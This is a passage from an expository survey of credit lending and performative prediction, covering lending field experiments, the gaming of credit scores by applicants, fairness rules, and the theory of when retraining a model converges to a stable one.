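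Adverse selection may be stronger among new customers. Everyone in the experiment had already borrowed from the lender and repaid, and among them the advertised rate mattered less for people with more past loans. The working paper estimates that, at the average of 4.3 past loans, the relationship with the lender had removed 43% of the selection effect. The lender tried to include new customers by writing to 8,000 people on purchased mailing lists, but only three responded.

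A lender usually can't learn any of this from its ordinary records. It has a label for every loan, but if its rate depends only on predicted risk, two people with the same prediction always pay the same rate, and the records don't show how either would have done at a different one. Making the prediction conditional on the rate doesn't help when similar people never get different rates. This is the same overlap problem that arises with approvals. The lender also has no outcomes for people who declined its offer, so a high rate creates missing labels just as a refusal does.

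### Loan size

A lender can also respond to high predicted risk by lending less. Adams, Einav and Levin (2007), in *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending*, studied an American used-car dealer that lent to people with low incomes and poor credit records. Its loans averaged about $11,000, usually at 25% to 30% annual interest, and more than half ended in default. The researchers estimated that borrowing $1,000 more raised a given buyer's default rate by over 17%, based on differences in car prices and minimum down payments that buyers had not chosen.

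This measures the effect of loan size, not the interest rate, but both change the monthly payment. On an $11,000 loan over 42 months, raising the rate from 25% to 30% increases the payment by about 8%, as much as borrowing roughly $850 more. If loan size affected defaults only through the payment, the higher rate would raise defaults by about 14%. But a larger loan may also raise defaults in another way, because someone who owes more on the same car has more reason to give it up and stop paying.

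The dealer required larger down payments from buyers it considered risky. Without the required down payments, buyers in the worst credit category would have borrowed about $180 more than those in the best, but with them they borrowed less. Since smaller loans defaulted less often, the dealer's prediction of high risk was partly self-defeating. The same prediction would have been self-fulfilling if the dealer had only raised the interest rate. How a prediction affects defaults therefore depends on how the lender responds to it.

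Adams and colleagues also found adverse selection within risk categories. Buyers who chose to put down an extra $1,000, for reasons the dealer couldn't see, were 17% less likely to default than others with the same car and the same debt.

Loan size had the opposite effect in a study of payday loans, which are small advances against the borrower's next pay cheque. In *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, Dobbie and Skiba (2013) used cutoffs in the rules that set borrowing limits to estimate that a loan $50 larger lowered the chance of default by 17% to 33%. People who chose to borrow $50 more under the same limit were still 16% to 47% more likely to default, which is the usual direction of selection. A lender therefore can't assume that an estimate from car loans holds for another product, or even that it has the right sign.

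### Refusal and the missing credit record

A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the refusal adds nothing to their repayment history. At most, it leaves an inquiry on their credit file, which records that a lender checked it. The next lender sees as little repayment history as before and may refuse for that reason.

Chien and colleagues cite an outdated figure of about 26 million Americans without a credit record. It came from a 2015 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and described December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) lowers it to 13.5 million, mainly because the original data omitted files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The estimate for December 2020 is 7.0 million, or 2.7% of adults. These figures include people whose files contain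 only credit inquiries.

The correction mostly moved people from one category to another. It raised the 2010 estimate of people with a file but no credit score from 17.2 million to 29.7 million, while the total without a score stayed at about 43 million. By 2020 that total had fallen to about 32 million, or one adult in eight. A lender that requires a score will refuse any of them who apply. Kambara and Luce do not estimate how many had applied for credit and been refused, and some probably did not want to borrow.

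### Lending to marginal applicants in South Africa

Refusal can also affect a person's life, and so their ability to repay. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) tested this with the same South African lender, whose managers thought branch staff were too strict. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted the new applicants they would normally refuse into hopeless cases and marginal ones. A computer then randomly chose 325 of the 787 marginal applicants for the officers to approve.

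The officers' pay depended partly on how their loans performed, and they followed the instruction only 53% of the time. The trial therefore compares everyone the computer picked with everyone it didn't, whether or not they got a loan. Approved applicants usually paid the lender's standard rate for new customers, about 200% a year.

Surveyors interviewed 626 of the 787 applicants six to twelve months later. Applicants picked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, although everyone had been employed when they applied. They were also 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in the household. The loans may have helped them keep getting to work after shocks such as a car breakdown. But on a separate question about leaving a job, the difference was only 2.8 points, so the 11-point estimate may be too high. Those picked for approval also scored worse on an index of depression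 and stress, though the difference was marginally significant. The Nigerian trial of automatic approval found better well-being but no significant change in income after three months, so the evidence on how small loans affect borrowers is mixed.

If being refused a loan does make people more likely to lose their jobs, it raises their risk of default, and the prediction that led to the refusal is partly self-fulfilling. The lender doesn't see this effect because its loan book contains no refused applicants, and one who reapplies a year later without a job looks like a poor risk.

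Applicants picked for approval were also more likely to have a credit score, by 7.9 percentage points a year after the trial and 7.1 points after two years. Among people who had a score, the loans had no detectable effect on it.

The marginal loans seem to have made money, but substantially less than ordinary ones. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of them in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans the same branches had approved for new customers in the usual way. Karlan and Zinman estimate that the marginal loans earned about $32 each, though the figure depends on how one counts staff costs. It also covers only those of the 325 applicants whom loan officers agreed to approve, who were probably the better risks.

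### Borrowers who know that lenders share records

A credit record affects borrowers' behaviour only if they know about it. Liao, Martin and colleagues ran two experiments in April 2017 on Quant Group, a Chinese online lending platform (*What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, 2021). Only about a quarter of the population had a file at China's public credit registry, and many borrowers did not know whether their lender reported to it. The lender in both experiments did report to the registry, so the researchers changed only what borrowers knew.

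In the first experiment, 1,464 new borrowers who had already decided to take a loan got a text message confirming the transfer. For 332 of them, the message added that the lender would report repayment or default to the registry. Their default rate was 5.9 percentage points lower than the other borrowers' rate, a large difference given an overall rate of about 10%.

The second experiment gave the warning earlier, to 1,189 of 2,631 approved applicants who had not yet decided whether to borrow. The warning raised the share who took the loan by 3.3 percentage points. Liao and colleagues think applicants were mainly attracted by the chance to build a record and later borrow from banks. The default rate was 3.7 points lower among those warned.

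A warning given after the decision can change only how hard people try to repay, whereas an earlier one can also change who borrows. Comparing the two therefore separates these effects, much as the surprise rates did in South Africa. The reductions in default from the early and late warnings differ by 2.2 points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size, so the warning seems to have worked mainly by making people try harder to repay.

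Reporting can make a model's predictions wrong by changing how borrowers behave. If the platform had trained a model on unwarned borrowers and then started warning everyone, the model would have predicted too many defaults. The platform's records would show fewer defaults, but not whether the warning, a better economy or a safer group of customers had caused the drop. The experiments could isolate the warning's effect because borrowers were randomly chosen to receive it.

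### Improving and gaming the score

Applicants can also rearrange their finances to suit the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues give a similar example from education, in which families buy books after learning that the number of books at home helps predict a pupil's success. The books may improve the child's chances of admission without making the child any better at school.

The same distinction between improvement and gaming applies to credit. Paying off a credit card debt is improvement, because it lowers an applicant's monthly costs and so raises their true chance of repaying a new loan along with the predicted one. An applicant who is added to a relative's old credit card may get a longer credit file while their income and habits stay the same. This is gaming, because only the prediction changes.

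Suppose the example lender has 100 applicants with an old account, who default 5% of the time, and 100 without one, who default 20% of the time. It refuses the second group because their risk is above its 15% cutoff. Applicants learn about the rule, and 50 of those refused acquire an old account. The lender now approves 150 people at a predicted risk of 5%.

- If the 50 have only gamed the score, 10 of them default, and so do 5 of the original 100. The actual default rate is 10%, twice the prediction, and the lender loses $250 on the 50 new loans.
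- If the change has really made them as safe as the original 100, the default rate stays at 5% and the lender earns $500 on the new loans.

Gaming makes the model less accurate, because riskier applicants change their features to join the group it rates as low risk. A lender can detect this in its own records more easily than most of the effects above, because it approves the people who game the score and sees their defaults. But a recession would also raise defaults among applicants with good scores, so the lender would have to check whether the rise was concentrated among people whose features had recently changed. Retraining on these defaults would give less weight to having an old account, which would be unfair to applicants who have honestly held one for years.

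Lenders have difficulty recognizing when borrowers become safer. If people pay off debt and the model already gives better scores for low debt, its predictions stay accurate and the records look normal. In simulations by Chien and colleagues, advice to rejected applicants worked much better when the features they changed affected repayment. A lender that publishes what raises its scores therefore has good reason to reward things that make repayment easier.

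### When a loan raises or lowers a score

A loan can help or hurt a borrower's credit record, depending on whether they repay. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of this effect to examine lending rules meant to help a disadvantaged group. Kehrenberg and colleagues count this work as performative prediction, because the rules change the people the next model will apply to.

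The model covers a single round of lending. Each applicant has a score, which determines their chance of repaying, *p*. If they get a loan and repay, their score rises by a fixed amount, and if they default, it falls by a larger one. If the lender refuses them, it stays the same. In their simulations with American credit scores, Liu, Dean and colleagues used a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. The expected change for an approved applicant is then

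75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150 points,

which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. The example lender breaks even at 85%. Loans to people who would repay between 67% and 85% of the time therefore raise their scores on average but lose the lender money. Below 67%, both sides lose.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 200 applicants. Of these, 60 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 60 have a 75% chance, and 80 have a 40% chance.

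| Applicants approved | Lender's profit | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| The safest 60 | $300 | +15.8 |
| The safest 120 | −$300 | +21.4 |
| All 200 | −$3,900 | −2.6 |

A lender that wants only profit approves the safest 60 applicants, which raises the group's average score, but approving 120 would raise it the most. Beyond that, the gains shrink, and if the lender approves everyone, the average ends up lower than if it had made no loans at all.

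One common proposal would require the lender to approve the same share of each group. A lender that approves 60% of its other applicants would then approve 120 of the 200 people here, which is the best outcome for the group. A lender that approves all its other applicants, as the example lender does with long-file applicants, would have to approve all 200, and the group's average score would fall. Another proposal would require the lender to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that either rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how the scores are distributed. A lender that only maximizes profit never lowers the average, provided its break-even point is stricter than the borrowers' own.

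These conclusions depend on knowing how often each kind of applicant would repay, and the lender has no outcomes for the kinds of applicants it refuses. If it underestimates a group's repayment rate, as the example lender does with short-file applicants, its profit-seeking rule approves too few people, and a rule that forces it to approve more is more likely to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues reach the same conclusion about this kind of measurement error. Lending to a small random sample of refused applicants would show whether the lender's estimates are too low.

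The model also ignores the interest rate and assumes that refusal does no harm, which the South African employment results call into question. Its score changes are assumptions too. If repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, loans repaid 71.5% of the time, like the marginal ones in South Africa, would raise the average borrower's score by about 11 points. Only about half of the applicants picked for approval got a loan, so the expected difference between the trial's two groups would be five or six points. Karlan and Zinman's estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 11 points, so a change that small could easily have gone undetected.

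## When retraining settles: the theory of performative stability

A lender whose decisions change its borrowers can retrain on the new data, but the new model will then change the borrowers again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which retraining settles. Economists had asked a similar question about public forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a forecast with enough reach changes the economy it describes and so can't be relied on. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast still comes true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*.

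### Stable and optimal models

Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, such as the weights in a scorecard. Let *z* stand for one applicant's features and outcome, and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that outcome. The distribution map *D* gives the distribution of applicants and outcomes, *D*(*θ*), when the lender uses model *θ*. The lender doesn't know this map and can only learn about it by using a model and looking at the data that follow.

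The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

"Risk" here means average loss, not an applicant's chance of default. Retraining, which theorists call repeated risk minimization, starts from the data produced under the current model *θ*ₜ and picks the model that fits them best:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimizes E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ).

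A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A lender can check stability from its own records by retraining and seeing whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would itself produce, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this makes an optimal model much harder to certify. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the lender's data never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

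### A worked example

Suppose a lender gives everyone in a group the same predicted default risk, *θ*, and sets its price accordingly. A higher price causes more defaults, so the group's true default rate is

0.08 + 0.2*θ*.

If the lender predicted zero risk, 8% of borrowers would default. Each additional 10 percentage points of predicted risk raises the true default rate by 2 points. The slope, 0.2, is the feedback strength *b*, which measures how much the true outcome changes when the prediction changes by one unit.

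The lender uses squared loss, the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The prediction that minimizes the average loss is the observed default rate, so each round's default rate becomes the next round's prediction.

| Round | Predicted risk | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.1016 |
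| 3 | 0.1016 | 0.1003 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Retraining settles at 0.10, the only prediction that comes true. But it is not the optimal prediction. If a borrower defaults with probability *p*, the average squared loss is *p* − 2*pθ* + *θ*². Putting in *p* = 0.08 + 0.2*θ* gives

PR(*θ*) = 0.08 + 0.04*θ* + 0.6*θ*²,

which rises with *θ*, so the lowest possible loss comes from predicting 0. That loss is 0.08, compared with 0.09 for the stable prediction.

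The optimal model predicts that nobody will default, but 8% of its borrowers do. It still has the lower loss because it leads to lower prices, which reduce defaults and make outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a change in loss into learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means moving the data. Suppose the lender switches from predicting a default rate of 0.10 to predicting 0. On the current borrowers, the new model's loss is 0.10, which is worse than the old model's 0.09. Once the lower price has reduced defaults, the loss falls by 0.02 to 0.08. The lender would never find this model by fitting its existing data, because the model has a higher loss on those data.

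An optimal model isn't necessarily good for the lender or its borrowers either. A price set for zero risk might not cover the 8% who default. Squared loss is also low whenever outcomes are predictable, even if they are defaults. Suppose the true default rate were 0.1 + 0.9*θ*. The only prediction that comes true is then 1. If the lender predicts that everybody will default, everybody does at the resulting price. The loss is zero, so this model is both stable and optimal, even though only 10% would have defaulted if the lender had predicted no risk. Retraining from 0.10 gives 0.19, then 0.271, and so on upwards. A lender that refuses anyone above 15% would stop lending to the group after one round and never observe the later increases.

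Feedback can also exaggerate differences between groups. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on a feature and on the prediction itself. In a lending version, suppose one group of applicants would default 70% of the time and another 30% if predictions had no effect, and each rate rises or falls by a fifth of the amount its prediction is above or below 50%. The stable model then predicts 75% and 25%, and those become the actual default rates. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. It overstates the gap because doing so pushes the outcomes apart, which makes them easier to predict.

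### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three constants satisfy one inequality.

- **Sensitivity (*ε*)** is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The theorem measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. In the worked example, raising *θ* from 0.10 to 0.20 changes 2 outcomes in 100 from repayment to default. The data shift by 0.02 for a change of 0.1 in the model, so *ε* is 0.2.
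- **Smoothness (*β*)** limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The gradient is the slope that tells the training procedure which way to adjust the model and how strongly. If a data point or the model moves by one unit, the gradient changes by at most *β*.
- **Strong convexity (*γ*)** means that the loss curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. The gradient grows by at least *γ* for each unit of distance from the bottom.

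With half the squared loss, ½(*y* − *θ*)², the gradient is *θ* − *y*, so *β* and *γ* are both 1. (Halving the loss doesn't change which model is best.)

Let *G*(*θ*) be the model that retraining produces from the data of model *θ*. The theorem states that for any two models *θ* and *φ*,

distance between *G*(*θ*) and *G*(*φ*) ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*) × distance between *θ* and *φ*.

If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. The proof goes as follows:

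1. Use *θ* and *φ* separately. The two datasets differ by at most *ε* times the distance between the models.
2. Retrain on each. *G*(*φ*) fits the data from *φ* best, so its average gradient on them is zero (unless the best fit lies at the edge of the allowed range, where a similar argument works).
3. Evaluate *G*(*φ*) on the data from *θ* instead. By smoothness, its gradient there is at most *εβ* times the distance between *θ* and *φ*.
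4. The best model for those data is *G*(*θ*). By strong convexity, the gradient at *G*(*φ*) is at least *γ* times the distance between *G*(*φ*) and *G*(*θ*).
5. Put the two limits together and divide by *γ*.

Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so each round multiplies the gap between the current model and the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the worked example this factor is 0.2, and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.04 to 0.008.

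A factor just below 1 still gives convergence, but too slowly to help a lender. Shrinking the gap from 0.20 to 0.001 or less takes 4 rounds at a factor of 0.2 but 51 rounds at 0.9. If a lender rebuilds its model every two years, that is 8 years compared with about a century.

A modeller can shrink the factor by adding a penalty on large parameters, which raises *γ*, but the penalty also changes the model that retraining converges to. In the worked example, adding ½*θ*² to the halved loss cuts the factor from 0.2 to 0.1, but retraining then settles at a predicted risk of 4.4%, while the true default rate is 8.9%. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn that forcing convergence in this way can eliminate the meaningful stable models.

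Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the worked example, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.10. The bound is most useful when borrowers respond weakly, because the stable model is then nearly optimal and the lender loses little by just retraining.

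### Simulated applicants who game a credit model

The simulation in *Performative Prediction* (2020) uses credit records for 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, from a public competition on the website Kaggle. Each record has ten features, and applicants can adjust three of them: the share of available credit they are using, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. The lender fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

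Before each round, every applicant shifted each adjustable feature by *ε* times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk. If a feature had a weight of 0.5 and *ε* was 1, everyone shifted that feature by half a standard deviation. These shifts were pure gaming, because they did not change anyone's chance of default.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when *ε* was small and did not settle when it was large. In a smaller version with two features, both adjustable, the models settled near the optimum when *ε* was small and oscillated when it was large.

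The theorem covered only one of the values the researchers tried, *ε* = 0.01. At that value, an applicant facing a weight of 0.5 moves a feature by a two-hundredth of a standard deviation, which is hardly a response. But the theorem's condition is based on the worst case, and retraining can settle even when the condition isn't met. The researchers also tried updating the model by a single gradient step per round. This converged for small *ε*, although none of the values met the stricter condition under which they had proved that the method converges.

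The simulation is a weak guide to real applicants. Every simulated applicant knew the model's weights and adjusted in exact proportion to them, whether or not they needed to, and nearly half the sample defaulted. The simulation is mainly useful for showing that the same retraining procedure, run on the same records, can settle or fail to settle depending only on how strongly people respond.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

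Perdomo and colleagues show that each condition is necessary by dropping it and constructing a case in which retraining fails.

| Condition dropped | Example | What retraining does |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Loss proportional to *yθ*, with *θ* between −1 and 1 and outcome *εθ* | Jumps between −1 and 1, however small *ε* is |
| Smoothness | A loss with a sharp kink, and outcome *εθ* | Jumps between 2 and −1/(2*ε*) |
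| *εβ*/*γ* below 1 | Squared loss, outcome 1 + *θ* | Rises by 1 every round without end |
| A distribution map without jumps | Squared loss, outcome 0 if *θ* is at least ½ and 1 otherwise | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

In the case without strong convexity, the loss is a straight line, so a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of its range to the other. This matters for credit because logistic loss is convex but not strongly convex unless the modeller adds a penalty. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that strong convexity of the average loss is enough, which is easier to satisfy than a condition on each applicant's loss.

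Lenders are most likely to violate the last condition, because they act on cutoffs. The example lender's short-file applicants default 10% of the time at its usual price and 16% at a higher one. Suppose the lender charges the higher price to anyone with a predicted risk above 13%. If it starts with a prediction of 10%, it charges the usual price, sees 10% default and keeps its prediction. If an unlucky first sample gives a prediction of 20%, it charges the higher price, sees 16% default and retrains to 16%, where it stays. Both models are stable and perfectly calibrated, and which price the group pays depends on chance in the first sample.

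A cutoff can also mean that no stable model exists. Suppose short-file applicants would default 16% of the time on full-sized loans but 10% on smaller ones, and the lender makes smaller loans to anyone whose predicted default rate is above 13%. If the model predicts 16%, the lender makes smaller loans and 10% of these applicants default. The next model therefore predicts 10%, so the lender returns to full-sized loans and the default rate goes back to 16%. The rate keeps alternating as the lender retrains, and retraining more often would only make it alternate faster.

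### Choosing at random between models

Several results from 2026 deal with such cases by letting the lender use more than one model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study mixtures, in which the lender picks one of several models at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the combined data that the mixture produces.

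A lender can provably always find a stable mixture of models, however people respond and whether or not its decisions involve cutoffs. It can use any learning procedure with low regret, meaning that the successive models together do almost as well as the best single model chosen in hindsight. Picking at random among those models gives a nearly stable mixture. For strongly convex losses, retraining on all the data gathered so far has low regret, and the mixture's remaining gap from stability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of rounds.

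If the lender that swings between 16% and 10% trains on its whole history instead of the latest round, its predictions are 16%, 13%, 14% and 13%, and they gradually settle at 13%. It makes small loans in about half the rounds, so the average default rate is 13%. No single prediction would fit the pooled records better, so the lender has no reason to move away from 13%.

Lenders that keep old loans in their training data may therefore be more stable than the basic theory suggests, but they also settle more slowly. In the worked example, the prediction starts at 0.30 and moves to 0.14, 0.124 and 0.118 when the lender retrains on all its data, and to 0.14, 0.108 and 0.1016 when it retrains on only the latest round. A mixture also treats identical applicants differently by chance, as a lending lottery does. It is stable only on average, because each prediction of about 13% in the example is wrong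 for the loans that follow it, which default at either 10% or 16%.

The number of models a lender must try is another obstacle. In Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), this number grows roughly as the number of parameters times the logarithm of 1 over the tolerated error, and no method can do much better in general when the tolerance is small. For a scorecard with 20 weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 90 models, ignoring constants and smaller factors. An online platform might manage this in a few years, but a lender that waits a year for its labels could not.

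The same paper shows that averaging the parameters of a mixture's models gives a single stable model when *εβ*/*γ* is at most 1 and the mixture meets a slightly stricter definition of stability. This holds even at exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail, and the work required does not grow as the ratio approaches 1.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once the ratio is slightly above 1, finding even one stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even with squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since the one-parameter example takes only a line of algebra to solve. The result also concerns the worst case, so a particular lender's problem might be much easier.

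### Limited data, slow responses and outside changes

The original theorem assumes that the lender has unlimited data in every round. Perdomo and colleagues extended it to finite samples, but the number of loans needed grew exponentially with the number of features. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement by showing that a lender can update its model gradually, even from one outcome at a time, and still reach the stable model whenever *εβ*/*γ* is below 1. At 1 or above, full retraining can fail, and so can gradual updates, whatever their step size.

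Mendler-Dünner and colleagues distinguish greedy deployment, which releases a new model after every update, from lazy deployment, which makes many updates on data from one model before replacing it. In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when people responded weakly to the model, and lazy deployment did better when they responded more strongly. Lazy deployment needs fewer models but more data. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops lets a model keep learning in use, so they already work in the lazy way, and the theory suggests that they lose little by this caution when feedback is moderate.

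The theorem measures the distance between models by their parameters, which makes little sense for neural networks. Two networks with different weights can give every applicant the same prediction, and a lender using either would get the same borrowers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead defines the distribution map on a model's predictions, so networks with the same predictions produce the same data. This change would also suit decision trees, which have no natural list of weights to compare, though the paper deals with networks.

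Borrowers may also take time to respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Brown and colleagues in which the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one, and retraining still converges under a suitable version of the sensitivity condition. In the worked example, if the default rate starts at 30% and moves only halfway each round towards the level that the current price implies, retraining gives 22%, 17.2% and 14.3%. The rate still converges to 10%, but its distance from 10% shrinks by 40% a round instead of 80%. A lender that watched only the first round would see the rate fall by 8 percentage points and underestimate how strongly its prices affect borrowers.

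Lee and Zrnic add a source of data that changes independently of the lender. It supplies a share *α* of the data, and the rest responds to the lender's model. If half of the worked example's borrowers don't react to its prices, and a recession raises their default rate from 10% to 20%, the stable prediction rises from 10% to about 15.6%. Successive rounds of retraining give 15%, then 15.5%. Because only half of the data responds to the model, the convergence condition now allows twice the sensitivity.

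The guarantee is also weaker because the stable model now moves, and the lender's total excess loss depends on how far it moves over time. Retraining works well if the economy changes gradually but badly if it swings sharply. A lender that rebuilds its model every two years, using labels that are a year old, would spend much of a short recession using a model trained on data from the boom.

Lenders also share customers. When one raises its price, some of its safer applicants go to a competitor, so each lender's data depend on every lender's model. A set of models is stable if no lender would change its model after retraining on its own data. The convergence results still hold when the combined feedback is weak enough. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) provides statistical methods for estimating stable models with one or several predictors.

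### Searching for the optimum

A lender that wants the optimal model has to learn how its borrowers respond, which it can't do by fitting current data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists derivative-free, bandit and plug-in methods for this.

A lender using a derivative-free method tries slightly different models and moves towards whichever gives the lower loss. This means deliberately varying its prices, as the South African lender did when it randomized interest rates. Small variations are hard to learn from. If the lender in the worked example used predictions of 0.10 and 0.12 on two random groups, the default rates would be 10% and 10.4%, and it would need about 90,000 loans in each group to tell the rates apart reliably. With predictions of 0.10 and 0.30, the rates would be 10% and 14%, and about 1,000 loans in each group would be enough, but the lender would be overcharging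 about 1,000 people.

Local search can also miss the optimum. In the example where the true rate is 0.1 + 0.9*θ*, the performative risk is 0.1 + 0.7*θ* − 0.8*θ*², which rises until *θ* is about 0.44 and then falls to zero at 1. A lender starting at 0.20 would find that lower predictions reduce its loss, move to 0 and never reach the optimum at 1. Its borrowers would be much better off at 0 than at 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that performative risk can curve downwards even when retraining converges. In one-parameter examples like this, it does so whenever *b* is above ½.

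Bandit methods, which learn by trial, explore more widely but rule out some models without trying them. After using one model, the lender can compute any other model's loss on the same data. The sensitivity *ε* limits how much that loss could change once the other model had altered the data. Suppose the lender in the worked example has used 0.10, with a loss of 0.09, and is considering 0.50, which has a loss of 0.25 on the current data. Switching could shift the default rate by at most 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and so lower the loss by at most 0.08, to 0.17. That is still above 0.09, so the lender can discard 0.50 without charging anyone that price. To do this, the lender needs to know an upper limit on *ε*, which it would have to get from experiments.

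Plug-in methods assume a formula for the response, estimate it from such experiments and then calculate the best model. If the formula is a straight line, testing two prices is enough to estimate it. But the result is only as good as the formula. Larger loans raised defaults in one market and lowered them in another, so there is little reason to trust a formula borrowed from elsewhere.

### Uncertainty about a stable model

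A lender that retrains on samples gets only an estimate of the stable model, so it may want a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute one for repeated retraining and tests the method in a simulated loan market.

In this market the lender sets interest rates based on predicted risk, and higher rates drive away safer borrowers. Each borrower has a risk score *x* between 0 and 1, and the chance of default rises from 27% at *x* = 0 to 73% at *x* = 1. Some borrowers come from a group whose scores are evenly spread, and others from a group with mostly high scores. As the model's single parameter increases, the share from the riskier group grows, up to 80%. The lender's rates change who borrows but not how likely any given person is to default.

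The researchers simulated the market 10,000 times with weak feedback and 10,000 times with strong feedback. The weak case had 6 rounds of retraining with 2,000 loans each, and the strong case had 20 rounds with 10,000 loans each. The table shows how often each type of 95% interval contained the stable model.

| Interval | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Train once and ignore feedback | 82.0% | 4.4% |
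| Retrain, counting only the latest round's sampling error | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Retrain, also counting errors from earlier rounds | 95.2% | 96.6% |

If a lender trained only once and feedback were strong, an ordinary confidence interval would almost always miss the stable model. It would be a valid interval for the best model on the lender's original data. Retraining fixes most of this, but the usual formula still understates the uncertainty, because an error in one model changes who borrows next, which affects the next model.

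The missing variance depends on how far the retrained model moves when the current one moves by one unit. In the strong market this was about 0.57 near the stable point. Each round therefore passes on 0.57², or about a third, of the previous round's variance. After many rounds the total variance is about one and a half times the variance from the latest sample alone, so intervals should be about 22% wider. In the weak market the figure was 0.008, so the correction made no difference.

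To apply the method, a lender needs to know how changing the model affects its data. Gao and colleagues estimate this by deploying one slightly altered model per parameter alongside the main model. That is easy with a single parameter, but a scorecard with 20 weights would need 20 altered versions in every round, each used on enough customers to detect a difference.

The simulated market also shows that a stable model can be inaccurate. Whatever its parameter, the model gives a borrower with a score of 0 a 50% risk, although the true figure is 27%. The stable model is the best of the available models for the borrowers it attracts, but it can still predict their risks incorrectly. The stable prediction in the worked example was accurate because a single number can match a single default rate.

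*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) covers uncertainty about individual outcomes rather than about the model. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction, so that the range contains the true outcome a chosen share of the time. The paper extends this method to the data that repeated retraining eventually produces. The sensitivity measure that determines whether retraining converges also determines whether this guarantee is possible, so a lender with strong feedback can lose both a stable model and reliable prediction ranges.

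## Retraining when feedback is strong or outcomes are missing

The 2020 theorem on retraining assumes that a model only weakly influences its data and that the lender sees an outcome for everyone. Farina and Perdomo call the first assumption "patently false in practice", partly because people often base decisions on cutoffs, which make outcomes change abruptly. Loan prices may have a milder effect. In the South African experiment, higher rates accounted for roughly one or two points of the nine-point gap in arrears between risk groups, a feedback strength of about 0.1 to 0.25. The second assumption is false for any lender that refuses applicants.

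### Strong feedback with a penalty

Moritz Hardt, who helped to prove the 2020 theorem, studies strong feedback in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026). He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. In a lending version, let *f*(*x*) be the predicted default risk for borrowers of type *x*, *s*(*x*) the stable signal and *b* the feedback strength. The true default rate is then

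*s*(*x*) + *b* × *f*(*x*).

The lender retrains with squared loss plus a penalty, *δ* times the squared prediction, which pulls every prediction towards zero. The best prediction is the observed default rate divided by 1 + *δ*, so each round gives

new *f*(*x*) = [*s*(*x*) + *b* × *f*(*x*)] / (1 + *δ*).

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the limit by *b*/(1 + *δ*). Retraining therefore converges to *s*(*x*)/(1 + *δ* − *b*) whenever the absolute value of *b* is below 1 + *δ*, even if *b* is above 1.

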